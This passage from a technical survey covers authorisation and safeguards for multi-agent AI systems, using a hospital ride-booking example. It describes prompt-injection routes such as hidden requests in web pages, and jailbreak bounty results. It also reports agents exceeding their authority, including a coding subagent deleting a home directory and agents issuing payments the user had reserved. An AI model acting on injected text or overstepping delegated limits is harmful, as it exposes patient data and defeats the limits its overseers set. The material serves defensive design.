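The issuer, `iss`, signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The audience, `aud`, is the only service that should accept it, so the claims agent can't use it to pose as the records agent elsewhere. The scope lists what the holder may do. The token stops working at its expiry time, which here is ten minutes after issue.

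RFC 8693 also supports impersonation, so a supplier's assurance that its product uses token exchange does not mean the logs will identify the agent. According to Darinor, the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al.) recommends replacing impersonation with delegated authority, but most systems that run agents have not done so.

The scope in this token is still broad, because `ride:request` would cover a ride for any patient. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions. With it, the hospital could request permission for one ride, for one membership number, on one date.

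Token theft is another risk. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the agent must sign each request with that key. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from exposure and misuse.

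### From the hospital's server to the insurer's

The hospital cannot issue this token itself because the claims agent accepts only tokens from the insurer's authorisation server. A design called OAuth identity chaining connects the hospital's authorisation server to the insurer's.

1. The records agent sends the hospital's authorisation server the nurse's token and its own credential, and asks for a grant addressed to the insurer's authorisation server.
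2. The hospital's server checks that this nurse may order rides and that the agent may act for nurses. It then signs a grant that expires within minutes. The claims agent would reject the grant, which is good only for requesting a token.
3. The records agent presents the grant to the insurer's authorisation server.
4. The insurer's server verifies the signature with a key that it obtained from the hospital beforehand. It also checks that the grant is addressed to it and has not expired.
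5. The insurer's server applies its own policy. It has probably never heard of nurse 4471, so it might treat the nurse as "ward staff at a partner hospital". It can allow less than the hospital asked for.
6. It issues its own access token, which the records agent sends to the claims agent with the request for a ride.

The hospital decides which of its staff and agents may request access, and the insurer decides what access they get. If their contract ends, the insurer can immediately refuse to issue new tokens, even though the hospital's signatures remain valid. Under the design, the insurer's server should also not issue refresh tokens, which would let the agent renew its access without a new grant. The agent then has to return regularly to the hospital's server for a new grant, which the hospital can refuse.

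The insurer still relies on the hospital to report truthfully that the nurse signed in and made the request. An attacker who took over the hospital's server could sign grants in any nurse's name, and the insurer's checks would all succeed. The insurer can limit the damage by restricting what any nurse at that hospital may request.

The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant applies the same pattern where several applications share one sign-in system. Suppose hospital staff use their work accounts to sign in to a rota program and an online document store, each from a different supplier. When an agent in the rota program needs a document, it sends the hospital's sign-in server a request for a grant that identifies the nurse, the rota program and the document store. The document store's authorisation server trusts the hospital's sign-in server, so it can turn the grant into a token without showing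 the nurse a consent screen. The hospital's administrators decide which applications may connect. This works well between a hospital and its suppliers, but it would not suit the insurer unless the insurer accepted hospital accounts for sign-in.

The IETF's OAuth working group adopted both designs as drafts, and in August 2026 NIST listed the Identity Assertion grant among emerging standards. Both designs build on older, finished standards. RFC 8693 covers the exchange in the first two steps, and RFC 7523, from 2015, covers the signed grant that the agent presents to the second server.

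NIST's project on agent identity concentrates on situations where one organisation has more control. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked in February for comments on questions such as how to delegate authority to an agent and how the agent should convey its intent. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to cover access by external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. The insurer's agent might count as a trusted partner, but the van operator's would not.

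NIST's August post applies older advice to agents. An agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and its tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and restricted to one audience. The post also warns against giving an agent broad permissions and relying on a person to approve each step, because people who see many prompts learn to click "allow". The promised follow-up on principles for durable design appeared in October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors.

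### A second hop

The claims agent now has to book a van. It can't forward the token it received, because the booking agent is not the audience. Instead it repeats the exchange, with the insurer's server issuing the grant and the booking service's server issuing the token:

```
{
  "iss":   "booking-authorisation-server",
  "sub":   "nurse-4471",
  "act":   { "sub": "claims-agent",
             "act": { "sub": "records-agent" } },
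  "aud":   "booking-agent",
  "scope": "ride:book",
  "exp":   "Thursday 14:08"
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the claims agent, which is acting now, and the inner one identifies the records agent, which acted before it. A third exchange would add another layer.

Under RFC 8693, a service that applies an access policy must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the history are for information only, and Darinor describes the result as a delegation chain that "nobody enforces yet". For example, the booking agent can refuse a request because it comes from the claims agent, but not because the records agent started the chain.

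The inner layers warrant caution because the booking service's server signed this token without ever having interacted with the records agent. It copied that part of the chain from the insurer's grant. A faulty or malicious server at the insurer could have listed any agent there, or left one out, and the final signature would still verify.

The hospital might still want to limit how far its authority can be passed on, as the gateway design by King and colleagues allows. It could record the number of handoffs remaining in a top-level field, and each authorisation server would subtract one before issuing the next token. RFC 8693 does not define such a field, so all three organisations would have to agree on it.

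A full history can also disclose too much. The insurer sent the booking service only two addresses, a time and the need for a wheelchair ramp, but the token also reveals that a nurse and a hospital's records agent were involved. The insurer could replace the nurse's identifier with a random reference and keep the full chain in its own log. Investigators could still trace the request, but only with the insurer's help.

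### Shrinking the scope

Delegated authority should stay the same or shrink at each step. If *S*₀ is the set of actions the nurse may take, *S*₁ what the records agent may do for the nurse and *S*₂ what the next agent may do, then *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀. For the ride, the steps might be:

| Holder | What it may do for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Nurse | Read and edit charts on the ward, order transport for its patients |
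| Records agent, at the insurer | Check cover and request one ride for one patient |
| Claims agent, at the booking service | Book one wheelchair-accessible ride on Friday at three |

RFC 8693 does not guarantee this. An agent requests a scope, and the authorisation server decides whether to grant it. Within one organisation, the server can compare the old and new lists of permissions. Between organisations the names differ, and a program cannot determine from the names alone whether the booking service's `ride:book` is narrower than the insurer's `ride:request`. People have to agree on a translation, which can be misunderstood in the same way as the permission to share "for transport". NIST mentions another specification in development, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the context of a request along a chain of calls so that authority narrows as it is passed on.

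The nurse has no authority to spend the insurer's money, so permission to pay $95 for the van cannot be part of what the nurse delegated. The claims agent combines the nurse's request, which determines the patient and the journey, with the insurer's authority, which determines the price. Hardy's compiler had the same problem of combining authority from two sources. If the token merges the nurse's and the insurer's authority into a single `ride:book` permission, an attacker who persuades the claims agent to book some other journey can charge it to the insurer. A safer token would state the journey and the price limit separately, and the booking service would check both.

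Cryptography can ensure that authority only shrinks as it is passed on, provided the same organisation issues the credential and checks it at the end. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues described in 2014, work this way. Suppose the hospital wants to let others fetch a mobility assessment. It uses a secret key *k* to compute *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*), where *id* identifies the credential and HMAC is a keyed function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The records agent receives *id* and *s*₀. To add a restriction *c*, such as "expires at 14:10", it computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*) and passes on *id*, *c* and *s*₁, keeping *s*₀ to itself.

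The next agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove *c*, because that would require *s*₀, which it cannot recover from *s*₁. When the hospital gets the credential back, it recomputes the whole sequence from *k* and checks each restriction. No agent in the chain has to contact an authorisation server. However, the hospital must be able to evaluate every restriction, and no program can evaluate one such as "only if the patient really needs it".

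### What a valid token leaves open

A chain of valid tokens has cryptographic continuity, meaning that each issuer vouched for the next step and nobody altered the result. The signatures give no assurance of semantic continuity, which is whether the last agent is still doing what the nurse asked.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request. They separate the delegation graph, which records who gave authority to whom, from the provenance graph, which records where the content behind an action came from. They want the enforcement point to check both before each tool call. In the ride example, the van operator's web page belongs only in the provenance graph. The hidden request on that page for a discharge summary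 can travel back to the hospital through agents with valid delegated authority, and an OAuth token records nothing about the page.

Adding a purpose to the token would help more with investigating misuse than with preventing it, for the same reason that AGNTCY's permissions do not enforce the nurse's objective. A fixed list of documents for each purpose would settle most cases, but someone would have to write that list.

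A token also does not control what happens to data after an agent has fetched it. The permission could include a condition such as "delete after the journey", but the hospital could not enforce it on the booking service's computers.

The agent may also be manipulated between receiving a token and using it. If the booking agent gets its token at 14:00 and reads a malicious page at 14:03, the token still works. DPoP does not help, because the manipulated agent has the right key. A two-minute token would have expired by then, but the agent could request another, and that request would look the same to the server as the first.

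Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, treat this as the common cause of many attacks on agents. Permissions stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes with what it reads. Permission to read email, for example, covers both summarising meeting notes and extracting password-reset links. They propose allowing an action only if

*T*(belief) × *T*(intention) / *R*(action) ≥ θ

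where the two *T* values measure trust in the agent's information and in its plan, *R* measures how much damage the action could do, and θ is a safety threshold. There are two thresholds, so a middling result goes to the user for confirmation. Suppose the hospital sets them at 1 and 1.5, and rates releasing an assessment at *R* = 0.5. With both trust values at 0.9, the ratio is 1.62 and the release goes ahead. If reading an unknown web page lowers trust in the agent's information to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.72 and the server refuses.

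The numbers are hard to obtain. Lowering the trust value whenever an agent reads a public page, as in Biba's low-water mark policy, would block a booking agent that has to read such pages all day. Rating the agent's plan requires a judgement about language, and a model that makes it has the usual weaknesses of guard models.

Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions fail, but it is a weaker argument than their email example. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes the root directory if and only if that program halts. A verifier that could always predict whether such an agent would break its rules would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so nobody can predict the behaviour of every agent in advance. But a reference monitor doesn't need to predict the deletion, because it can refuse when the agent attempts it. In the email example,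 the agent takes only permitted actions, so the monitor has no forbidden action to refuse.

### Do restrictions survive a handoff?

An instruction can also lose its meaning without an attacker, because each agent restates the task in its own words for the next. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory, but a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the damage to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

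Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured how often agents take actions that the user has reserved. They wrote 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task combines work that the user wants done with actions that the user reserves. In one, agents must validate a set of supplier payments and prepare them for approval, but must not issue any payment. The agents have tools for both preparing and issuing payments, so an agent trying to complete the task can issue them without permission. The tasks contain no prompt injection and no malicious agents.

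Xu and colleagues gave the same tasks to single agents, to networks of two to eight peers, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divided up the work and passed it down. Fixed rules detected whether an agent carried out a reserved action. Averaged over five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks with a reserved action carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | about 85% |
| Peer network | 0.7% | 86.1% |
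| Hierarchy | 11.7% | 97.1% |

Agents in hierarchies got more done but exceeded their authority far more often. They carried out reserved actions in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervision and in 19.8% with three levels. Adding peers made almost no difference, so the number of agents does not explain the increase. But the deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and tool calls, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these from the effect of depth.

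A language model judged whether the restriction had reached the agent that needed it. Even with three levels, more than seven in ten losses of the restriction happened at the first handoff. Later levels mainly added more agents that could act on instructions already missing the restriction.

*MasDrift* attributes the failure to coordination rather than model strength, but its results only partly support this. In hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, the restriction was often lost, yet the agents carried out reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol supervised agents running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the figure was 24.9%, worse than the 9.4% for hierarchies of Nano alone. A strong model at the bottom of the chain evidently avoids reserved actions even when no agent has passed on the restriction, but companies have an obvious financial reason to use a cheaper model there.

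### Keeping the original request

Xu and colleagues then tested two defences. In both, a separate model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a rule for each tool stating what it may be used on and whether the agent may use it now, only after the user approves, or never. A monitor checks each call before it runs. It allows a call that fits a "now" rule, refuses one that is out of scope or covered by "never", and asks for confirmation if the scope is unclear or the rule requires approval.

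One defence stores the rules outside the team of agents and checks every call against that original copy. The other passes the rules along with the work, and each agent may tighten but never loosen them for the next agent, much as scope should shrink from one token to the next.

| | Original rules kept outside | Rules passed along and tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions carried out | Fewer with every combination of models | None |
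| Required calls blocked | Up to 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Effect on tasks completed | Changes of at most 4.5 percentage points | Losses of up to 36.3 percentage points |
| Extra text for models to process | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

Passing the rules along stopped every violation but also much of the work, because the delegating agents could not foresee what later agents would need and restricted them too much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other defence, because the test automatically approved every request for confirmation. A user who read the requests and refused the improper ones would have prevented more of the remaining violations.

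The experiment used simulated offices, without OAuth tokens or separate organisations, so its percentages cannot be used to predict how often a chain of tokens would fail. But it suggests that language models should not decide how far to narrow the scope. An authorisation server could apply a fixed rule to transport requests rather than guessing that the booking agent does not need the pick-up address.

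It also favours checking against the nurse's original request wherever possible. This is fairly easy for the mobility assessment, because the document is on the hospital's server and the hospital can keep the rules it derived from the nurse's request there too. When a token arrives from the booking agent, the server can check it against those rules, regardless of what the agents in between have told each other.

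The insurer's money is harder to protect, because the insurer never saw the nurse's request. The hospital could send the insurer the request's original wording, but that might mention the hip operation or another patient. Alternatively, the insurer could describe each proposed booking to the hospital's server and ask whether it fits the request. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little about the patient, but no van could be booked while the hospital's server was down, and the hospital would learn about every booking the insurer considered.

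## Signed approvals checked at the tool

An access token can stay valid after the agent holding it has read a malicious page, so an organisation may want a further check on actions that could cause serious losses or are hard to undo. People or trusted services can sign an approval of the specific action, which the tool verifies before acting. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses such approvals and tests how language models behave around them.

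### Three relations in one reimbursement

The main example Zhu and colleagues use is a $100 expense claim that the company's records show as unapproved. An email agent nevertheless passes on a message that says "the expense is approved", with a signature attached. A payment agent reads the message and decides whether to call the payment tool. They distinguish three relations that are easy to confuse in such a system.

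| Relation | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Who can deliver a message to whom | The email agent can write to the payment agent |
| Authorisation | Whose signatures together approve an action | Any two of three managers can approve the payment |
| Execution | Who can ask the tool to act, and whether the tool checks for approval first | The payment agent can ask, and the tool checks |

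Communication is a directed graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it can message. Authorisation is a hypergraph, whose edges can link groups of any size, because a policy may need several signers together. Execution is a graph linking agents to actions, with a flag on each link for whether the tool checks the approval.

Permission for one action does not grant permission for another. The email agent can forward the managers' signatures but cannot sign, and the payment agent can request a payment but cannot approve it. In the ServiceNow attack, by contrast, an ordinary user could get a restricted ticket copied just by delivering a message.

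### What the payment tool checks

The payment agent submits a proof, which is a collection of signed statements. The tool pays only if the proof meets three conditions:

- It is bound to this action. The signed statements name this expense, this payment and this version of the claim, so approvals for a $40 taxi cannot release $100.
- It is fresh, meaning that the signatures fall within a set time window.
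- It contains a qualified set of signers, such as two of the three managers.

Let *π* be the proof, *S*(*π*) the set of people whose signatures the tool has authenticated, and 𝒬 the list of qualified sets. The tool accepts if

Bind(*π*) ∧ Fresh(*π*) ∧ ∃*Q* ∈ 𝒬 : *Q* ⊆ *S*(*π*)

Two signatures from the same manager count as one approval. A fixed program makes all these checks, so a persuasive message cannot change the result. The guarantee requires complete mediation, which means the payment agent must have no way to send money that bypasses the checks.

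A theft in April 2026 shows why approvals need to be fresh. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reported the loss at Drift, a cryptocurrency platform where any two of five council members could approve an administrative change. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the thieves tricked two members into pre-signing transactions that handed over control of the platform. Such transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but the thieves used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. Two genuine members had signed, so the quorum was complete. A strict time limit would not have stopped the trick, but it would have forced the thieves to collect and use both signatures within about 90 seconds.

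### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut, written κ, as the size of the smallest qualified set:

κ = min |*Q*|, taken over all *Q* in 𝒬

κ is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. If manager A alone can approve expenses, 𝒬 = {{A}} and κ = 1. If any two of A, B and C can approve them, 𝒬 = {{A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C}} and κ = 2. If the finance director can approve payments alone in an emergency, κ falls to 1, no matter how many managers must normally sign.

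The figure assumes that each signer controls a separate credential, that nobody can forge a signature, and that honest signers don't endorse unsupported claims. Suppose A and B both give their signing keys to the same assistant agent, which approves routine expenses for them. An attacker who takes over the assistant can sign as both managers. The proof contains two distinct names and passes, so one compromise is enough even though the formula still gives κ = 2. The payment tool cannot detect this because both signatures are genuine, so the company would have to find out how its managers store their keys.

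Policies with the same cut can also differ in risk and convenience. If each manager has an independent 90% chance of being available each day, a rule that requires both A and B can be met on 81% of days, while a rule that requires any two of three managers can be met on 97.2%. But the second rule also gives an attacker more pairs of keys to try to steal. If each manager's key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that an attacker gets enough keys to approve a request rises from 0.25% to about 0.73%.

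Signed approvals also cause delays. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, observes that waiting for supervisors may take longer than verifying their signatures. Supervisors could approve a class of low-risk actions in advance, but the paper recommends tying approvals for high-risk actions to one robot, one version of its mission, and an expiry time.

A policy may also call for a different number of signers than the system actually requires. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest group of people or agents that could achieve each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, in three coding tools. In the approval modes of OpenAI's Codex, the main agent could achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only with a reviewer. In Full Access mode, it could achieve all 599 alone. OpenCode's Plan mode stops its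 main agent from editing files in the usual way but still lets it use the command line, so a single agent could achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the less restricted Build mode.

The same measurements show that adding an agent does not necessarily add a safeguard. The extra agents that Codex can start have the same authority as the main one, so they give attackers more targets without adding approvers. Likewise, a second payment agent would not change κ unless the tool also required that agent's signature. Google's Gemini CLI can require a second model to review actions, which raises the average number of participants needed in its default mode from 1.86 to 2.84. That count treats the reviewing model as a full participant, although the same injected text might mislead both models.

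### Routes, rewriting and identity cues

Zhu and colleagues ran separate experiments on the three relations, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each task had one version in which the claim was true and another in which it was false. The acting model could request the protected action, take a safe step such as seeking confirmation, or do nothing. It saw the same text in both versions, so the rates measure how much a model relies on a claim, not how well it detects lies.

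One experiment varied the route a message took but kept its final wording fixed. Across 120 tasks and 12,480 model calls, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, defined as a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. This is expected, since the acting model read the same words each time. The experiment is a useful control for the next one, in which agents along the route could rewrite the message.

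With rewriting, the route affected the results, but the direction of the effect varied by model. Zhu and colleagues used 30 tasks and four routes, labelled A to D. Under one approval policy, switching from route A to route D reduced completed actions on false claims by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points for Claude, made no difference for Nemotron, and increased them by 6.7 points for Llama. Valid proofs survived at least 97.5% of the time even on route D, so lost signatures explain little of these differences. The routes differed in several ways, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of rewriting. A company would need to test its own models before using these results to choose a safe arrangement of agents.

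Zhu and colleagues also varied what the message contained about its source. In 60 tasks, with no tool to carry out the action, three models requested it on false claims at these rates:

| What accompanied the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Authoritative wording | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| A verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope source details | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
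| Metadata that conferred no authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Nemotron stopped making requests when it was given a verified identity. Its request rate fell to zero on true claims, from 56.7%, as well as on false ones, so the drop on false claims does not show that it had become more careful about them. Metadata that should have been irrelevant raised its request rate to 83.3% for both true and false claims, so a cue's formatting may matter as much as its meaning. Claude and Llama mostly had request rates at or near 0% or 100%, which left little room for a cue to show an effect.

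In an earlier experiment with 24 tasks, combining a verified identity with delegated authority increased requests on false claims by 33 to 42 points for Claude and 33 to 38 for Nemotron, with similar increases on true claims. The results suggest that writing "verified" beside a sender's name can change how readily a model acts, in either direction, without helping it act on the right claims.

### Requested and committed actions

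The clearest case for checking at the tool comes from an experiment in which each model faced 240 false claims with invalid proofs across 48 tasks. An action is requested when the model asks the tool to perform it, and committed when the tool performs it.

| Model | Requested | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

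The last column contains zeros because the software is designed to refuse every invalid proof. The experiment measured how often the models requested an action. Counting only committed actions would make all four models look equally safe, although two of them would have acted on about half the false claims without the tool's check. But a well-guarded system with Llama would look dangerous if a test counted only requests. Developers need both figures, since the request rate indicates how much harm a flaw in the check could cause.

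After each of the 257 refusals, the model received the true state of the records, and every time it chose a safe step. This shows that the models can recover when given the facts, but not that they would have found the facts themselves.

Models do detect some defects. Zhu and colleagues tested ten kinds of faulty proof, and only the reuse of an old proof consistently reduced requests, by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. A model can read an expired date, but it cannot inspect a cryptographic fault that only the tool can detect.

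Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, offered a $5,000 bounty for getting past software that compares each tool call with a written policy. When the policy was permissive, attackers talked the model into breaking the rules in 74.6% of attempts, but a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The median check took 53 milliseconds. Because the test compared two policies, it supports using strict rules at the tool but doesn't show whether checking itself helps.

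### A valid proof of a false claim

The gate can establish that the right people signed the right statement recently, but not that the statement is true. If two of the three managers are dishonest, or an attacker has their keys, the gate can receive a signed statement that the $100 expense is approved when the records show that it is not. The tool will still pay, because the proof is complete, fresh and bound to that payment.

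Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks. When fewer signers were compromised than the authority cut, the system committed no actions based on false claims. Once the number reached the cut, it committed the action every time, whether the policy required one signer, two named signers or any two of three. Llama also completed every task in which the claim was true.

This evidence comes from one model, Llama, and Zhu and colleagues selected it in a way that makes the result look better. They excluded Claude and Nemotron, which formatted their answers properly in the pilot but failed checks on expected behavior. A model could fail those checks by being cautious. Llama had also requested more than half the actions with invalid proofs in the other experiment, so its perfect record below the cut does not show that it generally waits for proper approval.

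Earlier tests with Claude and Nemotron gave more mixed results. When one signature was enough, Claude's request rate on false claims rose from 0% to 40% after one signer was compromised. When the policy required two named signers, the rate stayed at 0% with one compromised and reached 33.3% with two. Nemotron requested the action in 40% to 50% of cases even with no compromised signers. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude requested only 0.8% of the justified actions, so a quorum may stop useful work if the model is reluctant to act on it.

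Zhu and colleagues also tested communication, authorisation and execution end to end, but discarded the results after an audit found that the forwarding agents had produced messages in the wrong format. The remaining experiments use artificial tasks and examine one boundary at a time, so they don't show how often a complete system would fail in practice.

A signer can also endorse a false claim without being dishonest or losing a key. In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from a bridge run by KelpDAO, which moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. The case did not depend on AI agents, but the bridge relied on the same kind of check, releasing tokens on one blockchain after a verifier signed that a matching event had occurred on another. According to the *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) by LayerZero, which ran the verifier, the thieves altered the servers from which the verifier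 read its information and overloaded the outside servers that could have contradicted the false data. Although its keys were safe, the verifier then produced a valid signature for an event that had never happened.

The bridge required only that one verifier, so its authority cut was 1. LayerZero argues that a second independent verifier would have forced the thieves to attack both at once. This is true if the second verifier reads from different servers. Two managers who approve an expense after reading the same falsified travel report are no better than one, even if each signs with a separate key.

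In the reimbursement example, the payment tool could look up the approval in the company's records before paying. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signatures with an independent check of the facts, though they did not test the combination. The check would catch the false claim unless the attacker could also alter the records.

### Signers from different organisations

Looking up the records is harder when another organisation holds them. Suppose the employee works for a consultancy and travelled for a client, which will reimburse the $100. The possible signers are the employee's manager and an accountant, both at the consultancy, and a project lead at the client. Under a two-of-three rule, κ = 2, but the consultancy's two signers can spend the client's money without the client's agreement.

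The client should instead require its project lead plus either of the others, so that 𝒬 = {{lead, manager}, {lead, accountant}}. The cut is still 2, but neither organisation can approve the payment alone. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) similarly collects signatures from different publishers, so an attacker has to compromise several of them. In its tests, requiring a quorum instead of one signer did not affect the detection of five other kinds of attack, so faults other than a compromised signer need their own checks.

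Organisations may also disagree about who chose the quorum. According to LayerZero, KelpDAO had changed its bridge from two required verifiers to one. KelpDAO replied that one verifier was LayerZero's documented default (yyctrader, *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*). It also said that the setup came up for review in eight meetings over about two and a half years (Unchained, *Kelp DAO claims LayerZero approved the setup it blamed*). LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any bridge on which it is the only required signer. A signer can set a minimum standard for the use of its signature, but a bridge's owner could still choose a less demanding verifier.

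The organisation that would bear the loss has the best reason to run the check. If the consultancy ran the verifier, the client would be relying on the consultancy's report that the signatures were valid. In a demonstration in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), one organisation evaluates a request under its policy and signs the result. The other verifies the signature, rejects a policy statement more than 300 seconds old, and makes its own decision.

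When an action affects several organisations, each can run a verifier. *Multi-Party Authorization of Maintenance Prescriptions on a Permissioned Blockchain* (Chen, Bekar and Skoogh, 2026) describes a test of this with a simulated equipment supplier, factory operator, maintenance contractor and auditor. The supplier's model recommended repairs, and the system had to decide whether to issue a work order. The researchers submitted nine altered recommendations, such as one that replaced the best repair with a more expensive one.

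| What the verifiers checked | Altered recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| Signatures only | 9 of 9 |
| Signatures and references to the approved records, model and policy | 4 of 9 |
| A fresh calculation from disclosed data | 1 of 9 |
| A cryptographic proof of the calculation | 0 of 9 |

The proof showed that the agreed model and decision rule had produced the recommendation, without revealing the supplier's model or the factory's data. This is stronger evidence than a signature alone, but a faulty sensor reading would still lead to a correctly calculated but wrong repair. The four organisations also had to agree in advance on the possible repairs, their costs and the acceptable risk. The test ran on a single computer, so it did not show how the system would perform across four separately managed networks. An expense approval is harder to prove in this way because it records a manager's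 decision, not the result of an agreed calculation.

An approval can be ambiguous, like the hospital's permission to share "for transport". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, give the example of a field called "authorised". To the consultancy it might mean that the employee was allowed to travel, and to the client that the payment may be made. The signed statement should therefore state the payment, the amount and who bears the cost.

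Reid and colleagues also describe a buyer who mistakenly gives a purchasing agent a $20,000 limit, then corrects it to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. A fresh signature on the final order would not help if the signer relied on the old limit. The buyer's system should look up the current limit immediately before committing, and the marketplace could add a cooling-off period. Without that period, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, because the buyer cannot cancel an order in the seller's system.

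## Information-flow labels inside and between agents

A signed approval shows who authorised an action, but not which documents led the agent to propose it. Information-flow control (IFC) tracks this by attaching a label to each piece of data as it enters a system. Software outside the model combines the labels when the agent combines data, and checks the resulting label against a policy before each tool call. Since 2025, several research groups have adapted this older technique to language-model agents.

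### The join rule and two policies

A label usually records who may read the data and whether its source is trusted. Combining two labels is called a join. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, use a join that keeps the restrictions of both inputs. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

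and *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* both are.

In the hospital example, the discharge time may go to the insurer and the booking service, but the patient's membership number may go only to the insurer. A sentence containing both may therefore go only to the insurer. If the sentence also draws on a van operator's web page, it becomes untrusted too.

Joined labels are less precise for a language model than for an ordinary program. Engineers can read a program and confirm that it ignores one of its input files, but a model's output may depend on anything in its context. The software therefore gives each output the join of the labels on everything the model has read, including text that did not affect the output.

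Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

1. An agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted.
2. An agent may send data only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers.

These apply Biba's integrity rule and Bell–LaPadula's secrecy rule to tool calls. The integrity rule would block the van operator's hidden demand for a discharge summary, provided the "untrusted" label was still attached when the demand reached the hospital. The secrecy rule would not stop the agent from obeying the demand, but it would limit any disclosure to data the recipient was already allowed to read.

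For tools that send data, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one of the two policies to hold. A nurse can then tell the agent to send a document to someone who is not on the document's list of readers, because the nurse's instruction is trusted, but a web page cannot cause the same release. Researchers call this robust declassification.

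The labels need as much protection as the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places them in the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. If a model could edit labels, an attacker could inject an instruction to mark a chart as public.

### CaMeL's two models

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design. Suppose a hospital clerk asks an agent to find a van with a ramp and send the operator the pick-up address. The plan might look like this:

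```
page    = read_web_page("accessible vans")
contact = ask_quarantined_model("Find the operator's email", page)
send_email(contact, pickup_address)
```

1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and writes this program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the web page and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags the page with its source and permitted readers.
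3. The quarantined model reads the page and returns an email address. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction to fetch a discharge summary has no effect beyond the text it returns. The address inherits the page's tags.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy function for that tool, which examines the tags on the recipient and the message and allows or refuses the call.

The last step is needed because an attacker can still change the data. The page might give the attacker's email address as the operator's, and the program would send the pick-up address there without departing from the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a recipient's address taken from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the attack, but it would also stop the clerk's agent from emailing any operator it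 found online, even an honest one.

CaMeL has other limits. It assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Its plan also cannot depend on what the agent finds along the way, so it cannot carry out an instruction such as "do whatever the ward manager's email asks". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that information can also leak through the program's behaviour. If a loop contacts a website as many times as the value of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the access log, even though every request is empty.

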